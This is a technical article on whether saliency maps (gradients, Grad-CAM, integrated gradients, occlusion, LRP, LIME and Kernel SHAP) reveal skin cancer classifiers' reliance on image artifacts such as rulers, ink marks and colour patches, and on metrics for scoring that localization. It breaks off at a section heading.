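# How well saliency maps localize known artifacts in skin cancer classifiers

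## What are saliency maps, and which image artifacts mislead skin cancer classifiers?

A saliency map, also called an attribution map or heat map, scores each pixel or region of a photograph by its contribution to a single model prediction. Developers of skin cancer classifiers use saliency maps to check whether a diagnosis is based on the lesion or on something beside it, such as a ruler, a pen mark or a sticker. This check is useful only if the map highlights what the classifier uses.

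### Dermoscopic images and the classifiers that read them

Most of these classifiers work on dermoscopic images, which are taken through a dermatoscope, a hand-held magnifier that a clinician usually presses against the skin. It reveals features of a lesion that are hard or impossible to see with the naked eye (Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues, 2024, *Dermoscopic dark corner artifacts removal*).

The main public source of such images is the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which pools photographs from clinics in many countries. ISIC also runs a challenge for automated diagnosis, and its public dataset grew from 900 images in 2016 to more than 33,000 in 2020 (Nunnari, Ezema and Sonntag, 2021, *The Effects of Masking in Melanoma Image Classification with CNNs*). The archive includes HAM10000, a large set of 10,015 images taken over 20 years at a university clinic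 in Vienna and a skin cancer practice in Queensland (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018, *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*). The images fall into seven diagnostic classes and include 6,705 of nevi (ordinary moles) and 1,113 of melanomas. Pathologists confirmed 53% of the diagnoses, and the rest depend on follow-up, expert consensus or microscopy of the living skin.

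Most skin cancer classifiers are convolutional neural networks. The network applies small filters to the image in successive layers and combines their outputs into one number per diagnosis, called the class score. A final step converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the classifier labels the image malignant if the probability of malignancy is above a threshold. Developers usually start with a network already trained to classify everyday photographs, replace its final layers and continue training it on skin images.

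Studies of these classifiers often report three measures of performance. Sensitivity is the share of malignant lesions that the classifier labels malignant, and specificity is the share of benign lesions that it labels benign. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that the classifier gives a random malignant lesion a higher score than a random benign one, so guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

A saliency map shows which parts of an image influence a classifier's score for a class. *Visualizing Convolutional Neural Networks to Improve Decision Support for Skin Lesion Classification* (Van Molle, De Strooper and colleagues, 2018) describes the simplest version, which computes the derivative of the score with respect to every pixel. A large value means that a small change to that pixel would change the score a lot. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal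 models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that saliency maps cannot highlight an image's overall brightness, because it has no location, and that highlighting an object does not reveal which of its properties matters.

### How artifacts come to track a diagnosis

An artifact is anything in the image that is not part of the lesion or the skin. A classifier can use an artifact as a shortcut when the artifact predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease. Artifacts are common. In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) found dark corners in 9,187 of the 25,331 images in the ISIC 2019 collection (36%), ruler marks in 3,445 (14%) and surgical ink in 621 (2%).

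Dermatologists draw on the skin next to suspicious lesions, often in gentian violet. They also measure the lesions that concern them, so a ruler correlates with malignancy whatever the lesion looks like, as Attia and Mukherjee (2026) note in *CAMEO*. A classifier that uses either cue relies on a clinician's existing suspicion. This raises its score on archived images but does not help a patient who wants an independent opinion.

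Coloured patches, by contrast, are associated with benign lesions. In the ISIC images collected for *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021), 46% of the benign lesions had an elliptical coloured patch beside them and none of the malignant ones did. Nauta and colleagues take these patches for colour calibration charts. *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (Bissoto, Valle and Avila, 2020) describes patches stuck to the patient's skin, and *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) lists band-aids among the known shortcuts in ISIC. These terms probably refer to some of the same objects. The most likely reason for the imbalance is that whoever used the patches was photographing benign moles.

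Dark corners appear because the device's lens is round and the picture is rectangular, which leaves a dark ring unless the photographer zooms in or crops. In one collection with equal numbers of melanomas and other lesions, dark corners were more common in the melanoma images. When Pewton and colleagues pulled out every image with dark corners, they got 2,062 melanomas and had to add 1,493 other lesions from elsewhere to match them. This may be partly because melanomas tend to be large, and a photographer cannot zoom past the ring without cutting off a large lesion.

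The ring also varies in shape from one device to another, so it can indicate which clinic an image came from, as Attia and Mukherjee observe. In HAM10000, melanoma appears in 24 of the 3,954 images (0.6%) that Tschandl and colleagues drew from one mole-monitoring system in Vienna, and in 342 of the 2,259 (15%) from the Queensland practice. Any trace of the camera that survived the curators' cropping and colour correction would therefore help to predict the diagnosis.

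### The four cases

A classifier may not rely on an artifact even if the artifact could serve as a shortcut. It relies on the artifact if its output changes when someone adds, removes or alters the artifact and changes nothing else. There are four possible cases, because the classifier may or may not rely on the artifact and the saliency map may or may not highlight it.

| | Map highlights the artifact | Map does not highlight the artifact |
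|---|---|---|
| Classifier relies on the artifact | Correct detection | Miss |
| Classifier does not rely on it | False alarm | Correct clearance |

Misses and false alarms need separate counts because a method can avoid one by producing more of the other. A map that highlighted every ruler in every image would never miss a ruler, but it couldn't show whether the classifier had used it. This could happen in practice because rulers are high-contrast objects, and Attia and Mukherjee say that rulers attract the saliency method as well as the classifier.

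To place an image in the table, an auditor has to know from evidence other than the saliency map whether the classifier relies on the artifact.

### Evidence that a classifier relies on an artifact

The best evidence comes from photographing the same lesion with and without an artifact. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) did this with 130 lesions, before and after applying violet ink. Both pictures are real, and each lesion is its own control, but someone has to plan the photographs while the patient is there.

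A second, easier way to test an artifact is to edit it into existing images. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) digitally added scale bars from different manufacturers to images of 130 lesions, 107 of them benign, and tested a market-approved classifier on them. Without a scale bar, specificity was 87.9%. Four of the six bar designs cut it to between 0% and 43.9%, so the classifier called most or all of the benign moles melanomas. None of the designs changed sensitivity significantly. "Ruler" is therefore too broad a name for the artifact, since one design can greatly change a classifier's output while another hardly affects it.

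Removing an artifact is harder than inserting one, because the area it covered has to be filled in. Nauta and colleagues trained a second network to fill the coloured patches with plausible skin, then measured the average absolute change in predicted probability and the share of images whose prediction crossed the decision threshold. They first had to enlarge the patch outlines, because leftover colour at the edges could lead the network to restore the patch. To check whether the filling itself affected the classifier, they also filled random ellipses in images without patches. The predictions barely changed on average, but sensitivity fell from 0.902 to 0.870, and some of the larger drops in predicted probability occurred where the fill covered part of the lesion.

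An insertion test shows that an object changes a classifier's output, but does not by itself show why. Nauta and colleagues retrained their classifier on images from which they had painted out the patches. When they then pasted patches into malignant images, its sensitivity still fell from 0.839 to 0.512. Filling the same areas with skin caused no such drop, so the patches had not simply hidden something important. The researchers suspect that an object unlike anything in the training data makes the predictions unreliable. By the definition above, this classifier relies on the patch because its output changes, but it cannot have learned the link between patches and benign moles from images without patches.

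Rane and colleagues avoided this problem by controlling the training data. They inserted the outline of a microscope lens into a chosen percentage of the melanoma images and trained a separate classifier for each percentage. The artifact contributed more to accuracy as the percentage increased, and the classifier at 0% was trained without it.

That clean classifier also shows why correlation ranks last. Rane and colleagues audited it with sets of test images in which the correlation between lens and melanoma rose steadily from 0.30 to 0.94. A linear probe, a simple model that tries to read the artifact off the classifier's internal activations, gave the lens a rising share of importance, up to 12%, even though only the test images had changed. The classifier's early layers did encode the lens, as they encode most things in a picture, but that signal faded before the output. In 2018, Van Molle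 and colleagues had similarly found internal filters that responded to rulers, gel and reflections, and cautioned that this established no causal link to the diagnosis.

In a test on synthetic images, Janizek and colleagues trained models on a feature whose relationship to the label was reversed in the audit images. A method that ignored the models' internals correctly identified the direction of the feature's effect in 18% of trials, compared with 92% for a method that used the models' gradients.

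### Classifiers that work without the lesion

The best-known sign of bias in these datasets comes from *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, in which Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) erased the lesion step by step and trained a new network at each step. On 2,594 ISIC images, the AUC was 86.3% with the full image. It fell to 77.3% when they blacked out the inside of the lesion, leaving only its silhouette, and to 77.1% when they covered the silhouette with a black box. When they enlarged the box to cover about 70% of the image, the AUC was still 71.1%. Entirely black images gave 50%, which is chance level.

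The paper compares this result with a benchmark in which 157 German dermatologists scored 67%, though the comparison is loose because the dermatologists saw different images. The result is surprising even without the comparison, because it means that something outside the lesion predicts the diagnosis.

The experiment does not support the conclusion that the rulers and ink are to blame, partly because the size and position of the box still carried hints. The box was centred on the lesion and enlarged when the lesion did not fit. In their 2020 follow-up, Bissoto and colleagues replaced everything outside the lesion with the average of the training images, leaving little except the geometry of the box. The AUC of the most heavily covered version fell from 71.1% to 59.8%, so nearly half of its margin over chance remained with no real background left.

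The follow-up team also looked for the cause directly by hand-labelling seven artifacts in 3,466 images: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches. Networks could detect each artifact easily, with AUCs from 85% to 98% on the full ISIC images, but each correlated only modestly with malignancy. The classifiers may be combining many weak cues, but the researchers think it more probable that the cause is something people cannot see, such as small differences in equipment or procedure. If they are right, nobody could outline part of the signal on an image, and a saliency map that highlights nothing suspicious does not rule out such a cause.

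These networks were all trained on images with the lesion erased, and they may have learned different features than they would have with the lesion present. Nunnari and colleagues ran the reverse experiment on 7,818 ISIC images, keeping the lesion and a narrow rim of skin and blacking out everything else. The AUC fell only from 0.948 to 0.930. The surroundings are enough for a fair guess, but they add little once the lesion is visible. Both results describe the data, so finding out whether a particular classifier relies on a particular ruler requires an intervention test on that classifier.

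### Why auditors reach for a map

Intervention tests are laborious, and someone has to suspect an artifact before testing for it. Taking paired photographs requires patients, and removing artifacts requires an outline of each one and a network to paint over it. Nauta and colleagues concede that their method works only for a bias that people can easily identify and separate from the rest of the image.

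A saliency map needs only the trained classifier and one ordinary image, and it can draw attention to an artifact that nobody had thought of. It is therefore often the only check anyone runs, and Attia and Mukherjee remark that users seldom validate the maps themselves. If the map misses the classifier's reliance on an artifact, a team may trust a classifier that may call a melanoma benign because of a sticker beside it. A false alarm can lead the team to discard images or retrain the model to fix a fault it does not have.

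Saliency maps sometimes fail to show what a network is using. Bissoto and colleagues first tried using them to study their own networks, but dropped the idea because the maps from Grad-CAM, one of the most popular methods, were too coarse.

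## How do the main methods compute a map, and what can each miss?

The best-known saliency methods are the input gradient, Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). They compute different quantities, so they miss different artifacts. We can work out from the formulas which misses are possible, but we need experiments to measure how often they happen on real skin images.

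Below, x is the image, xᵢ is the value of pixel i, and S(x) is the class score, here the score for melanoma. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Most convolutional networks apply it after nearly every layer.

An auditor can also map the probability instead of the score, but this map can miss an artifact when the classifier is confident. Suppose the probability of melanoma is 0.999, which means that the melanoma score exceeds the benign score by about 6.9. If an ink mark adds 2 of those 6.9 points, removing it lowers the probability only to 0.993. A map of the probability would then show almost nothing at the ink, although the ink accounts for more than a quarter of the difference between the scores.

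### A test case with two ink dots

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a very small network to show how a map can miss something that matters. Their example translates easily to skin images. Let x₁ and x₂ be the amount of ink at two spots beside a lesion, from 0 for clean skin to 1 for a full dot, and let the melanoma score be

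S = min(1, x₁ + x₂).

One dot is enough to raise the score to 1, and a second dot adds nothing. The audited image has both dots, so x₁ = x₂ = 1 and S = 1. Removing both dots would lower the score to 0, so the classifier relies on the ink, but removing only one would leave the score at 1.

The two dots are redundant evidence, and the score is saturated, meaning more of the same evidence no longer raises it. Real artifacts can easily have the same effect, because a ruler has dozens of nearly identical ticks and a clinician may draw several marks around one lesion.

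### The input gradient

The input gradient is the simple derivative map that Van Molle and colleagues describe:

Mᵢ = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

The computer runs the image through the network once to get the score, then works backwards through the layers once to get all the derivatives. A colour image has three values per pixel, so each pixel has three derivatives, and a common choice is to keep the largest absolute value. Some versions keep the sign. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the result as the model's first-order Taylor coefficient, which is the slope of the straight-line approximation that fits best around this image.

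A gradient map has the full resolution of the image, so a ruler tick two pixels wide can in principle appear on it. Suppose part of the network detects a tick by subtracting the brightness of the tick, d, from the brightness of the skin beside it, s, so that S = s − d. The derivative is +1 for the skin pixel and −1 for the tick, so after taking absolute values, the map highlights both equally. Raw gradient maps are also speckled, and a few bright pixels on a thin tick are hard to tell from speckle. SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by averaging the gradients of many noisy copies of the image, but it requires choosing how much noise to add.

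The gradient map is blank for the image with two ink dots. The total amount of ink is 2, well past the point where the score levels off, so making either dot slightly lighter doesn't change the score, and both derivatives are 0. The derivatives are correct, but they describe the effect of tiny changes to the image, and the auditor wants to know how the score would change if the ink were gone.

Gradient × input, a popular variant, multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value. It does not help here, because 0 × 1 is still 0. It can also produce false alarms. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a single unit whose output stays at zero until its input passes 10, then rises with the input. When the input is just above 10, the output is barely above zero, yet gradient × input assigns slightly more than 10 to the input and −10 to the unit's bias, a constant that does not appear on any map.

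### Grad-CAM

A convolutional network turns an image into successive stacks of feature maps, small grids that each record where one learned pattern occurs. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) builds its map from the last stack, because its patterns are the most closely tied to whole objects and it still roughly records their positions.

1. For each feature map Aₖ, average the derivative of the score over all Z positions in the grid: aₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂S/∂Aₖ(u, v). This gives one weight per feature map.
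2. Add up the feature maps with these weights and set negative totals to zero: L(u, v) = ReLU(Σₖ aₖAₖ(u, v)).
3. Enlarge the small grid to the size of the image.

Grad-CAM computes its map on a coarse grid. Selvaraju and colleagues used 14 by 14 cells, and many later networks end in a 7 by 7 grid, where each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide on a 224-pixel-wide image. An ink dot 10 pixels across fills less than 8% of such a cell. Even in the best case, where the dot lies in the middle of its cell and no other cell has a positive value, smooth enlargement spreads the peak into neighbouring cells, and only about 7% of the map's total attribution falls inside the dot.

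An auditor is more likely to guess that a ruler is the cause if it runs along the edge of the picture, because a whole row of cells can light up. If the ruler runs close to the lesion, the same cells contain both ticks and lesion border, and one number per cell cannot separate them. Selvaraju and colleagues report a similar failure on everyday photographs, where their maps did not highlight very thin bicycles. They attribute this to the low resolution. Taking the feature maps from an earlier layer gives smaller cells, but they found that localization gets steadily worse in earlier layers.

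The maps can reveal larger shortcuts. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on image search results in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. After they added female doctors and male nurses to the training images, test accuracy rose from 82% to 90%. A face or a band-aid can fill several cells of the grid, but an ink dot is too small to do so.

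The final ReLU can also hide an artifact, because it removes every region that counts against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues included it because the error in locating the named object rose from 59.65% to 74.98% without it. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the region that counts against "cat" is usually the dog, so removing it makes the cat map cleaner. In a skin image, the region that counts against "melanoma" may be a band-aid. If the classifier has learned to associate band-aids with benign moles, the band-aid lowers the melanoma score and disappears from the melanoma map. An auditor can recover it by reversing the sign of the gradients, which Selvaraju and colleagues propose as a way to show what would change the network's decision.

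Even a map with both signs can miss the band-aid if it explains only the melanoma score. A band-aid may raise the benign score without changing the melanoma score. The probability of melanoma then falls because it depends on both scores. The auditor can avoid this problem with any of the methods here by mapping the difference between the two scores.

Grad-CAM misses the two dots if each lies in its own cell of one feature map and the cap at 1 comes in a later layer. Both derivatives are then 0, so the feature map's weight is 0 and the Grad-CAM map is blank. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kanamugire and Djoumessi, 2026), a comparison of malaria classifiers, also describes saturation as a weakness of Grad-CAM, because the method evaluates the gradient at a single point.

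Whether Grad-CAM misses a saturated pattern depends on where the saturation happens. Some networks compute the score by averaging each feature map and adding up the averages with fixed weights. Nothing can saturate after the last feature map in these networks, so Grad-CAM can still highlight a pattern that saturated earlier. Networks with several more layers before the score, such as the VGG network in the original paper, can saturate in those layers, and Grad-CAM can then miss the pattern. They can also respond positively to a pattern in one part of the image and negatively to the same pattern elsewhere, and the averaging in step 1 can then cancel the two responses.

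### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed integrated gradients to deal with saturation. The method needs a baseline x′, an image that stands for the absence of any signal, and follows the gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the real image:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, the computer blends the baseline into the image in small steps, computes the gradient at each step, and multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between the pixel's value and its baseline value. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough. The attributions should add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property they call completeness, and they advise users to check the sum and add steps if it doesn't match.

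For the two dots, the baseline is clean skin, so x′₁ = x′₂ = 0. As the ink darkens along the path, the score rises until both dots are at half strength, when their total reaches 1, and then stays flat. The derivative for each dot is 1 in the first half of the path and 0 in the second, so it averages 0.5. Each dot therefore gets an attribution of 0.5, and the two sum to 1, the whole effect of the ink.

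This success depends on the baseline. For photographs, the usual choice is a black image. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend it because it contains no objects and may give cleaner edges than noise does. The two dots are the same color as a black baseline, so x₁ − x′₁ and x₂ − x′₂ are both 0, and so are the attributions. More generally, the formula multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, which is small for dark pixels when the baseline is black. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an ink pixel at 0.1 needs seven times the average gradient of a skin pixel at 0.7 to receive the same attribution.

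With a black baseline, the credit for a dark mark moves to the skin around it, because the attributions still have to add up to the change in score from the baseline. In the tick detector described above, S = s − d, with the skin at 0.7 and the tick at 0.1, the score is 0.6. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives 0.7 to the skin pixel and −0.1 to the tick. With a skin-coloured baseline of 0.7 for both pixels, it gives 0 to the skin and 0.6 to the tick. Both maps pass the completeness check, so the check can confirm that the calculation used enough steps but cannot reveal an unsuitable baseline.

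A black baseline is therefore a poor choice for auditing surgical ink or ruler ticks, and it is worst for dark corners. Fully black corners get exactly zero attribution, whatever the classifier does with them. Some software instead fills the baseline with zeros after rescaling the pixel values, which makes it the average colour of the images used to set the scale. This baseline suits dark ink better but hides anything close to that average colour, so an auditor needs to know which of the two a program uses.

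Sarpong and Commey list several other baselines, including a blurred copy of the image, the average of the training images, and a random sample of training images, with the attributions averaged over the sample. Each can miss something different. Blurring removes thin tick marks and small dots, so they differ from the baseline and can receive attribution. The middle of a broad band-aid looks nearly the same after blurring, so it receives almost no attribution.

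An auditor who already suspects a particular artifact can also use the same image with the artifact painted out as the baseline. Every other pixel then equals its baseline value and receives zero attribution, so the artifact receives the full difference in score. This total is exactly what an intervention test would measure. However, the location of the attribution is no longer a finding, because the choice of baseline determines it.

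Integrated gradients keeps the sign of each contribution. In a retinal photograph that Sundararajan and colleagues show, the inside of the lesions received negative attribution and the rim positive. Similarly, a band-aid that lowers the melanoma score can appear as a negative region, unless the auditor plots only absolute values or discards the negative ones. Grad-CAM's map for a class cannot show negative contributions to that class.

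### Occlusion

Occlusion covers part of the image and measures what happens to the output:

M(p) = S(x) − S(x with patch p covered)

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across each picture and plotted the probability of the correct class for each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face but not the ball in the same picture, the network's prediction changed to "tennis ball". The method needs only the network's inputs and outputs. Its map value M(p) is positive where covering the patch lowers the score and negative where covering it raises the score. Of the five methods, this one is the closest to an intervention test, which would cover only the artifact.

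The size of the square sets the map's resolution. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide for comparison with Grad-CAM and preferred 35 as a compromise between sharp and smooth maps. An ink dot 10 pixels across fills about 6% of a square that size. If only the dot affects the classifier's output, it appears on the map as a blob roughly as wide as the square. If the square also covers part of the lesion, the map cannot show whether the dot or the lesion caused the change.

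A ruler that crosses the whole image is hard to detect this way. A 35-pixel square hides less than a sixth of its length, and the remaining ticks may be enough to keep the score unchanged. The same thing happens with the two ink dots. Covering either dot leaves the score at 1, so the map is 0 at both, but a square large enough to cover both would lower the score by 1. Whether the map shows the ink can therefore depend on the width of the square.

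Covering every pair of positions would solve the problem for two dots, but it would take many runs through the network. A 35-pixel square moved in steps of 8 pixels has 576 positions on a 224-pixel image. These make 165,600 pairs, and each pair needs its own run. A ruler may require covering groups of many more than two positions.

The square also adds an object to the image, which a skin cancer classifier may treat as a sticker. If stickers lower the melanoma score, covering irrelevant skin with the square lowers it too, and the map wrongly shows that skin as evidence for melanoma. If the square covers a real band-aid, it replaces one sticker-like object with another, so the score hardly changes and the map misses the band-aid. This is a realistic worry because, in the experiments of Nauta and colleagues, pasted patches lowered the sensitivity even of a classifier trained on images without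 patches. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, warn of the same problem in microscope slides, where a solid block of colour does not resemble real tissue and distorts the map.

Filling the covered patch with something other than grey can reduce the effect. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant that uses random pixels. Another variant uses a second model to estimate, from the rest of the image, what the patch would probably contain, but this model may restore part of the artifact it was supposed to remove.

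### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP treats the class score as a quantity to hand back through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, call this quantity relevance. Its defining property is conservation, which means that the total stays the same in every layer:

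Σ R over the pixels = … = Σ R over the last hidden layer = S(x)

To split the relevance Rⱼ of a unit j among its inputs, LRP looks at what each input contributed when the network computed the score. Input i contributed zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ, its value times the weight of the connection, and the unit's total was zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ + bⱼ, where bⱼ is the bias. In the basic rule each input receives its proportional share:

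Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

An input that feeds several units adds up what it receives from all of them. The shares become huge when zⱼ is close to zero, so Bach and colleagues add a small number ε to the size of the denominator. This is the epsilon rule:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε × sign(zⱼ)) × Rⱼ

Conservation is then only approximate, because the bias keeps its own share and ε absorbs some more.

The positive-weight rule avoids small denominators in another way. It ignores all negative contributions and splits the relevance among the positive ones, written zᵢⱼ⁺:

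Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ⁺) × Rⱼ

*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains that this is a special case of Bach and colleagues' alpha-beta rule, which separates positive and negative contributions and lets the user choose how much each counts.

Under the epsilon rule, an LRP map has the resolution of the image and can show evidence for and against a class. However, it can miss a black ruler tick if the classifier's input encodes black as zero. The tick's pixels then contribute 0 × wᵢⱼ = 0 and receive no relevance, much as in integrated gradients with a black baseline. Shrikumar and colleagues note that the original rule, without the stabilizer, gives the same map as gradient × input up to a scaling factor, and that gradient × input implicitly compares the image with an image of zeros. Special rules for the first layer can avoid this problem by splitting relevance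 without regard to the pixel's value, and *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tested several of them.

A large ε suppresses faint signals. With ε = 0.1, a unit whose total is 5 passes on 98% of its relevance, while a unit whose total is 0.05 passes on only a third. If a small ink dot influences the score through many weakly active units, most of its relevance may be lost before it reaches the input. Published values of ε differ widely. The CLEVR-XAI study used 0.001, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) used 0.1, and *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used 1 in the final layer and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. The effect of ε depends on the size of the activations in each network, so these values are not directly comparable, but they show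 that "LRP" alone does not specify a method.

Like Grad-CAM, the positive-weight rule can miss evidence against a class. When the starting score is positive, the rule produces no negative relevance, so a band-aid that only lowers the melanoma score does not appear in the melanoma map. Its maps can also stay nearly the same when someone randomizes the weights of the network's later layers.

For the two dots, a network can compute the score as S = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). With both dots present, the expression inside the ReLU is −1, so the ReLU unit outputs 0. The score of 1 comes entirely from the constant 1, which is a bias. The epsilon rule therefore assigns all the relevance to the bias and none to the ReLU unit, so both dots receive 0. Conservation fails completely because the pixel relevances add up to 0 while the score is 1.

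A second network, x₁ + x₂ − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), computes the same score. If the biases keep their share of the relevance, both dots still receive 0. Some implementations leave the bias out of the denominator so that more relevance reaches the pixels. Each dot then receives 0.5 from the second network but still 0 from the first.

Sundararajan and colleagues criticize LRP because it can give different maps for two networks that always produce the same output, while Sarpong and Commey count the standard LRP rules as free of this defect. In the two-dot example, either view can be right, depending on how LRP treats the bias. This matters in practice because auditors sometimes merge neighbouring layers before they apply LRP. Merging leaves every prediction unchanged but can move the biases and so change the map.

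Several groups nevertheless prefer LRP for skin images. For example, *Reveal to Revise* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) uses it to trace band-aids, rulers and skin markers in ISIC classifiers.

### LIME and Kernel SHAP

LIME and Kernel SHAP hide many random combinations of regions, usually patches of similar colour, instead of one region at a time. They record the classifier's score for each combination and fit a simple additive model that predicts the score from which regions are visible. Each region's coefficient becomes its value on the map. The methods differ mainly in how much weight they give each combination in the fit. Kernel SHAP chooses the weights so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values, a concept from game theory. A region's Shapley value is its average effect on the score when regions are added one by one in every possible order.

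Shapley values and LIME can both detect redundant evidence, because some combinations hide both dots. Each dot comes before the other in half of the possible orders, where it raises the score by 1, and after it in the other half, where it adds nothing, so its Shapley value is 0.5. LIME also gives each dot 0.5 if all four combinations count equally. However, LIME normally gives more weight to combinations that hide little, and the stronger this weighting, the closer both values get to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues point out more generally that LIME's samples are not guaranteed to reach beyond the flat part of the score.

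Neither method can resolve details within a region. If the program puts a thin ruler and the surrounding skin into one region, the map cannot separate them. Both methods also have to fill the hidden regions, so they share occlusion's problem with objects that look like stickers.

Random sampling also adds noise. *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (Young, Booth and colleagues, 2019) ran Kernel SHAP and Grad-CAM twice on the same skin images and the same model, then compared the two runs using a similarity index where 1 means identical maps. Grad-CAM scored 1, and Kernel SHAP averaged 0.92. That difference is small for a large region, but it could matter for a faint value on a single dot.

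### The methods side by side

The table assumes the auditor maps the melanoma score of a classifier that takes 224-pixel images. The last column follows from the formulas, not from measured miss rates.

| Method | Resolution | Sign | Main settings | Artifact it is likeliest to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | One pixel, but speckled | Usually lost, because most maps use absolute values | Score or probability; amount of smoothing | Repeated marks that have saturated the score, such as several ink dots |
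| Grad-CAM | 32 pixels for a 7 by 7 grid | Positive only | Layer; class to explain | Small dots and thin ticks; a band-aid that counts towards "benign" |
| Integrated gradients | One pixel | Both | Baseline; number of steps | With a black baseline: dark corners, dark ink and black ticks |
| Occlusion | Width of the square, often about 35 pixels | Both | Size, step and filling of the square | A long ruler; a band-aid that resembles the square |
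| LRP, epsilon rule | One pixel | Both | ε; treatment of biases; rule for the first layer | Repeated marks that have saturated the score; black ticks if black is stored as zero |
| LRP, positive-weight rule | One pixel, but smoother | Positive only | Which layers use the rule | A band-aid that counts towards "benign" |
| LIME and Kernel SHAP | One region | Both | Regions; filling; number and weighting of samples | A thin ruler that shares its regions with skin |

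## How is it measured whether a map lands on an artifact?

Researchers compare the saliency map with an artifact mask, a pixel-level outline of the ruler, ink or band-aid, and compute a score. This lets them count misses and false alarms consistently, since two auditors looking at the same map can disagree about whether it highlights a ruler. The score measures only whether the map highlights the artifact, so researchers still need an intervention test to determine whether the classifier relies on it.

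Below, Rᵢ is the attribution of pixel i, A is the set of pixels inside the mask, and N is the number of pixels in the image. The area share is a = |A| / N.

### Artifact share and area share

The artifact share is the fraction of the map's total attribution that falls inside the mask:

artifact share = (Σ Rᵢ over A) / (Σ Rᵢ over the whole image)

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* introduced this score as "relevance mass accuracy" and applied it to computer-generated scenes, where every object's exact position is known. A uniform map gives every pixel the same value, so its artifact share equals the area share, which is the chance level.

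An artifact share is hard to interpret without the area share. Suppose a ruler covers 4% of one image and receives 24% of the attribution, while a band-aid covers 40% of another image and receives 45%. The band-aid has the higher artifact share, but it receives only 1.1 times what a uniform map would give it, compared with six times for the ruler. Area matters especially for dark corners because they are so large. If the visible field is a circle that just fits inside a square image, the corners cover 21% of the image, so a map with 20% of its attribution there is slightly below chance.

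*Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Asare, Sagoe and Kissi, 2026) reports both the attribution share and the area share for images from inside the gut, some of which contain an inset showing the position of the endoscope. The inset received 21.7% of the Grad-CAM attribution from one network, but it covered 18.3% of the image, so the ratio was only 1.19. Many papers omit the area share. Pahde and colleagues, for example, give LRP shares for artifacts in skin images without the areas needed to interpret them.

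The ratio of artifact share to area share, often called enrichment, cannot exceed 1/a, where a is the area share. This limit is 25 for the ruler and 2.5 for the band-aid, so ratios for artifacts of very different sizes are not directly comparable. A low artifact share can also be a strong signal. In the best case for Grad-CAM on a 7 by 7 grid, an ink dot 10 pixels across receives about 7% of the attribution but covers only 0.16% of a 224-pixel-wide image, so its enrichment is about 45.

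Another measure is the mean attribution per artifact pixel, (1/|A|) Σ Rᵢ over A. Dividing it by its chance level, the mean over the whole image, gives the enrichment again. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019) used this mean in *Global Saliency* to measure attribution on surgical ink. Without the division, the mean depends on the scale of the map, which can differ between classifiers. Pfau and colleagues found such a difference between two classifiers whose confidence values were statistically indistinguishable, and concluded that each model's attribution values need to be normalized separately.

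All these ratios require non-negative attributions. Suppose a map gives +0.8 to the lesion, +0.1 to the skin and −0.3 to a band-aid that counts against melanoma. The total is 0.6, so the band-aid's share is −50%, which makes no sense as a fraction. With absolute values the share is 25%, and with negative values set to zero it is 0%. The values for each pixel's three colour channels also have to be combined. The CLEVR-XAI study tried ten ways of turning the raw values into one non-negative number per pixel and reported the best result for each method. An auditor cannot pick the best result this way without already knowing where the map should point.

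### The most salient pixels and the peak

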